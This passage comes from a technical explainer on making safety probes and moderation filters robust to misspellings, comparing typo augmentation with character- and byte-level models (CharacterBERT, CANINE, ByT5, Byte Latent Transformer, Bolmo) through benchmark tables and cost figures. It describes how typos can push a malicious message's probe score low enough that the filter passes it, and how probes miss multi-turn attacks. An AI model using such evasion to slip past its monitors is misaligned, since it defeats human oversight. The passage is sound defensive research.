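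Neither change solved the other problems. All four probes missed at least a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns, although the training data included 41 such attacks. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable design and diverse training data. Their evidence on design is stronger, because they compared many designs on the same data but reported the effect of adding a type of example for only one design. Their results still give developers a good reason to test augmentation together with pooling or a suffix.

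They also combined a probe with a language model that judged only the messages the probe was uncertain about. Sending about 8% of messages to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. This combination might also help with typos. If a typo lowered a malicious message's score from 0.95 to 0.46, the message would fall in the uncertain range and go to the language model, which can usually still understand the request. The combination wouldn't help when typos push the score so low that the probe confidently passes the message.

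## Models that read characters or bytes

A fixed suffix moves the probe away from a typo, but the language model still has to process the broken-up word. Byte-level models avoid the break-up because they have no vocabulary of words and fragments. They read text one byte at a time, and an English letter takes one byte. Swapping two letters to turn "password" into "passwrod" changes two of the eight bytes and leaves the other six the same. A wrong letter changes one byte, a dropped letter removes one, and an extra letter adds one. In the seven-merge tokenizer from the first section, the same swap turned one token into five.

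A typo changes less of the input to a byte-level model than to a subword model, but it can still change the answer. A subword model looks up `password` in a table, while a byte-level model has to recognize the word from its eight letters, which it learned to do mostly from correct spellings.

### Four designs

CharacterBERT changes the least. El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues (2020), in *CharacterBERT*, kept BERT's layers and replaced its table of word pieces with a small network that builds one list of numbers for each word:

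1. Look up 16 numbers for every character in the word.
2. Slide a set of filters along the word, each of which responds to patterns between one and seven characters long.
3. Keep each filter's strongest response, wherever in the word it occurs.
4. Combine these responses into 768 numbers, the size that BERT's layers expect.

The typo "passwrod" keeps three of the six three-letter sequences in "password" (pas, ass and ssw), so filters that respond to those sequences will usually give the same output. Step 3 ignores position, so a missing letter early in the word doesn't disrupt the patterns after it. A missing space is still a problem because the model then receives two words as one.

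CANINE reads characters without dividing them into words. It uses a small network to combine neighbouring characters and shorten the sequence, then processes the result with a deep network like BERT's.

In *ByT5*, Xue, Barua and colleagues (2021) took an even simpler approach. They fed raw bytes into mT5, a standard Google language model, with few other changes. They made the part that processes the input three times as deep as the part that generates the output, and suspect that the extra layers compensate for the missing vocabulary table.

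Meta's Byte Latent Transformer groups bytes into "patches" of varying length. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, used a small language model to measure how uncertain each next byte is:

$$H_i=-\sum_{v} p(v\mid \text{earlier bytes})\,\ln p(v\mid \text{earlier bytes})$$

This quantity, the entropy, is 0 when the next byte is certain and about 0.69 when two bytes are equally likely. A new patch starts wherever the entropy is high or rises sharply, and the large, compute-intensive network runs once per patch. After "passwo" the next letter is easy to predict, but after "passwr" it isn't, so a new patch will probably start there. A typo can therefore still change how the text is divided. But unlike a model that uses a tokenizer, this one builds each patch from its bytes, so it still has access to the letters.

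### Comparing the two remedies

Tao and colleagues measured both remedies on sentence embeddings. They trained CANINE and three subword models (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) in the same way, then tested how well the similarity between two sentences' embeddings matched people's similarity ratings. With 10% of characters replaced at random, CANINE kept 70% of its clean score and the subword models kept 49% to 55%. With missing words instead of typos, all four kept 85% to 90%, so CANINE's advantage is specific to character noise.

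They also trained BERT with and without augmentation, which replaced half of the training pairs with pairs of a clean sentence and its misspelled copy. With augmentation, BERT kept 59% of its clean score under character noise, up from 52%, but scored slightly lower on clean text. Training on a mixture of character, keyboard and word errors worked about as well against character noise and also preserved robustness to missing words.

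Augmentation recovered 7 of the 48 percentage points that BERT had lost, or about 15%. CANINE lost 30 points, 36% less than the subword models' average of 47.

These results seem to favour character models, but each percentage is relative to the model's own clean score, and Tao and colleagues don't give CANINE's. If CANINE's clean score were 16% below BERT's, CANINE and the augmented BERT would do equally well on misspelled text (0.70 × 0.84 ≈ 0.59). The choice of subword model also matters about as much as augmentation. Nine ready-made embedding models with subword tokenizers kept between 51% and 63% of their clean scores without any typo training, so at least one kept more than the augmented BERT.

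Tao and colleagues didn't train CANINE on typos, but Xue and colleagues tested ByT5 and mT5 both with and without noise in the training data. The test data was noisy in both cases. Each model had 1.23 billion parameters, and the task was XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives accuracy, calculated from the drops they report. The percentage in brackets is the share of mT5's original drop that each remedy recovered.

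| Noise | mT5 | mT5 with noisy training | ByT5 | ByT5 with noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | – | 79.7 | – |
| 10% of letters dropped | 62.8 | 70.9 (44%) | 68.3 (30%) | 71.5 (48%) |
| 20% of letters repeated | 68.8 | 72.6 (31%) | 73.8 (41%) | 75.6 (55%) |
| Capitals with spaces between them | 46.7 | 49.1 (7%) | 55.3 (25%) | 71.0 (71%) |

For dropped letters, the noise most like ordinary typing errors, training on them helped more than switching from mT5 to the byte-level ByT5. After that training, switching added only 0.6 points. For repeated letters, switching helped somewhat more than training, and doing both helped more than either alone. Spaced-out capitals needed both, since training on them hardly helped mT5 but improved ByT5 by nearly 16 points.

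The effect of noisy training differed most between the two models on random capitals, where it increased mT5's loss from 19.2 points to 25.7 but reduced ByT5's from 5.9 to 1.5. Xue and colleagues trained only on English and tested in several languages, so mT5 may have learned English fragments that didn't help in the other languages. They didn't test this explanation.

The result for dropped letters conflicts with the advantage that Tao and colleagues found for reading characters. Tao and colleagues replaced letters instead of deleting them and corrupted half of the training pairs, while Xue and colleagues appear to have corrupted every training example. More noise in training would favour augmentation. A dropped letter is also missing for both kinds of model.

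Besides taking different input, ByT5 has wider layers and a deeper encoder than mT5, and it was pretrained on about a quarter as much text. Giving mT5 the same balance of encoder and decoder layers raised its clean accuracy on XNLI by 0.4 points, but Xue and colleagues didn't test that version on noisy text.

CharacterBERT and BERT are more closely matched, because El Boukkouri and colleagues gave them the same layers and pretraining text. They tested both models on pairs of sentences from clinical notes, after deleting, adding, replacing or swapping letters in a chosen share of the words. When trained on clean data, CharacterBERT scored less than 1 point higher than BERT on clean text, but about 5 points higher when 40% of the test words contained errors. When the training data also contained errors, both models' scores fell less and CharacterBERT stayed ahead. The paper reports these results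 only as a graph, so the share of the loss that each model recovered isn't available.

### What the combination leaves

With both remedies, ByT5 still scored 8.2 points lower on text with missing letters than on clean text. In a question-answering test, the drop was 19.5 points for ByT5 and 24.0 for mT5. Question answering is harder because the model has to spell the answer correctly, so it must restore the missing letters as well as understand the text.

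The early translation experiments also combined noise training with models that built words from characters. After noise training, Karpukhin and colleagues' German model still scored 10 BLEU points lower on heavily misspelled text than on clean text. Character input and noise training can work together, but neither experiment came close to removing the performance loss from missing letters or heavy misspelling.

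### The Byte Latent Transformer and its successors

Pagnoni and colleagues tested their design at the scale of a modern language model, with 8 billion parameters. They compared it with a model that used Llama 3's tokenizer and was trained on the same data, and with Meta's released Llama 3.1, which was trained on about 16 times as much. They used HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. None of the three models was trained specifically to handle this noise.

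| HellaSwag version | Llama 3 tokenizer | Byte Latent Transformer | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.1 | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| 10% of letters dropped | 53.8 | 58.2 | 57.3 |
| 20% of letters repeated | 57.0 | 66.6 | 61.5 |
| Random capitals | 55.3 | 65.7 | 65.0 |
| All capitals | 72.9 | 77.3 | 76.5 |
| Capitals with spaces between them | 45.6 | 57.9 | 61.3 |
| Average of the five noisy versions | 56.9 | 65.1 | 64.3 |

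The average advantage over the model trained on the same data is 8 points, as the paper claims. (Its own table prints an average of 64.3 for the byte model, which doesn't match the five scores and is probably a copy of the figure for Llama 3.1.)

The byte model's advantage is much smaller for typos. Dropped letters lowered the subword model's score by 25.3 points and the byte model's by 22.4, a loss only 11% smaller. Most of the average advantage comes from odd capitals, spacing and repeated letters. Llama 3.1 reached almost the same average with an ordinary tokenizer, which suggests that much more training data can improve robustness nearly as much as reading bytes.

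Those results date from December 2024. H-Net, a 2025 design, learns during training where to place the patch boundaries. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, converted a finished subword model, Olmo 3 7B, into one that reads bytes in patches. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, converted the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 without patches, so the whole network runs once for every byte.

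Both conversions made the models better at spelling tasks, such as inserting or swapping letters in a word. Without reasoning at length first, Zhang and colleagues' model scored 84.0 on CUTE, a benchmark of such tasks, up from 75.2 before conversion. Higher CUTE scores are not good evidence of robustness to typos, because manipulating the letters of a word on request is a different skill from understanding a misspelled word. The Byte Latent Transformer scored 54.1 on CUTE against 27.5 for the subword model, but its advantage on text with dropped letters was only 4.4 points.

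Bolmo also uses the old vocabulary by adding, at each byte, the embedding of the longest subword token that ends there. At the final d of "password", that could be the token for the whole word, but at the final d of "passwrod", it might be `rod`. This saves computation, but typos can still change which tokens the model looks up.

### When stable input doesn't help

Peters and Martins say the evidence is mixed on whether character and byte models resist noise better. In their own translation tests, how the tokenizer split the input mattered less than one might expect. With a keyboard error in every English word, GPT-3.5's tokenizer produced 2.23 tokens per word instead of 1.24, and the small OPUS model's produced 2.71 instead of 1.25. Both inputs were badly broken up, yet the estimated loss in translation into French was 8 points for GPT-3.5 and 73 for OPUS.

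Korean provides a sharper test because TowerInstruct splits a Korean word into 6.4 tokens on average, which is close to reading bytes, while NLLB uses only 2.0. The table shows how much of the clean token sequence survived when every word had an error (as an F1 score, where 100 means no change) and the estimated loss in translation quality into English.

| Error in every Korean word | Tokens preserved, TowerInstruct | Tokens preserved, NLLB | Quality lost, TowerInstruct | Quality lost, NLLB |
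|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters | 50.0 | 27.6 | 26.2 | 22.9 |
| Dropped letter | 62.4 | 35.1 | 24.6 | 20.8 |
| Doubled letter | 74.8 | 45.7 | 7.7 | 4.2 |
| Neighbouring key | 71.9 | 42.3 | 23.8 | 26.4 |

TowerInstruct's tokens changed far less with every kind of error, but its quality fell more with three of the four. Stable tokens may still help, but the models also differ in size, design and training data, and the result shows that such differences can easily outweigh any benefit.

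Two earlier results are consistent with this. The byte-level model in Altıntaş and colleagues' comparison was only about average on noisy English, and Pruthi and colleagues' attacks harmed a character-level network much more than a word-level one.

### The cost of reading bytes

Text makes a longer sequence as bytes than as tokens. mT5's tokenizer averages 4.1 bytes per token over its multilingual training text, so a 560-token message becomes about 2,300 bytes. Most of a network's computation grows in proportion to sequence length, and the part that compares every position with every other grows with the square of the length.

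ByT5 took about a third longer to pretrain than mT5. At inference, it was sometimes as fast as mT5 on single words but 6.4 to 9.5 times slower on XNLI, where the smallest ByT5 processed 1,339 examples per second and the smallest mT5 processed 8,632. Xue and colleagues call XNLI something of a worst case because the input is long and the answer is a single digit. A moderation filter similarly takes a long message and returns one label.

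The effect of reading bytes on accuracy with clean text depends on the model's size. On GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of English language tests, ByT5 scored 0.6 to 1.5 points lower than mT5 in the three sizes above a billion parameters. At 300 million parameters, it scored 4.9 points higher on GLUE and 7.6 points higher on SuperGLUE. A small filter for English alone would probably gain less from bytes, because the smallest mT5 uses 85% of its parameters for a vocabulary covering more than 100 languages, and an English filter would need a smaller share.

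CharacterBERT avoids the long sequences because its main layers still process one unit per word. Pretraining took 55 hours, compared with 26.5 for BERT, and fine-tuning was 19% slower on average, but the trained model ran slightly faster than BERT. It matched or beat BERT on four of five medical tasks and did slightly worse on the fifth, a small test of sentence similarity.

Patches solve most of the speed problem for larger models. The Byte Latent Transformer in the HellaSwag test used patches of about 4.5 bytes, similar in length to Llama 3's tokens. Longer patches need less computation but reduce accuracy somewhat. A version that started a new patch after each space averaged 6.1 bytes per patch and scored 58.0 over seven clean tests, compared with 60.0 for the subword model.

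Developers who already have a good subword model can convert it instead of training a new one from scratch. Pagnoni and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1, using 220 billion tokens of further training. Its score on the MMLU knowledge test fell only from 66.3 to 63.7, but its score on an easy set of science questions fell from 83.4 to 66.6. Bolmo's conversion took 39.3 billion tokens, less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget, and it came close to the original model on most standard tests.

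Zhang and colleagues' conversion took about 1,430 GPU-hours. The converted model showed no detectable loss on four tests, including a coding test, but scored 4 to 6 points lower on others, including a test of following instructions. Because it doesn't use patches, it writes Chinese at about a quarter of the original speed and takes 6.5 times as long to read a 64,000-byte prompt. It also repeated phrases in 46% of its answers. These changes suggest that conversion can alter behaviour learned in fine-tuning, so a developer who converted a safety-tuned model would have to check that it still refused harmful requests.

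Augmentation adds none of this run-time overhead, and it works with whatever model the developer already uses. Switching to bytes is also more practical for some safeguards than others. A moderation filter can read bytes even if the language model it protects reads tokens, but developers can't switch a probe to bytes without converting or replacing the language model itself.
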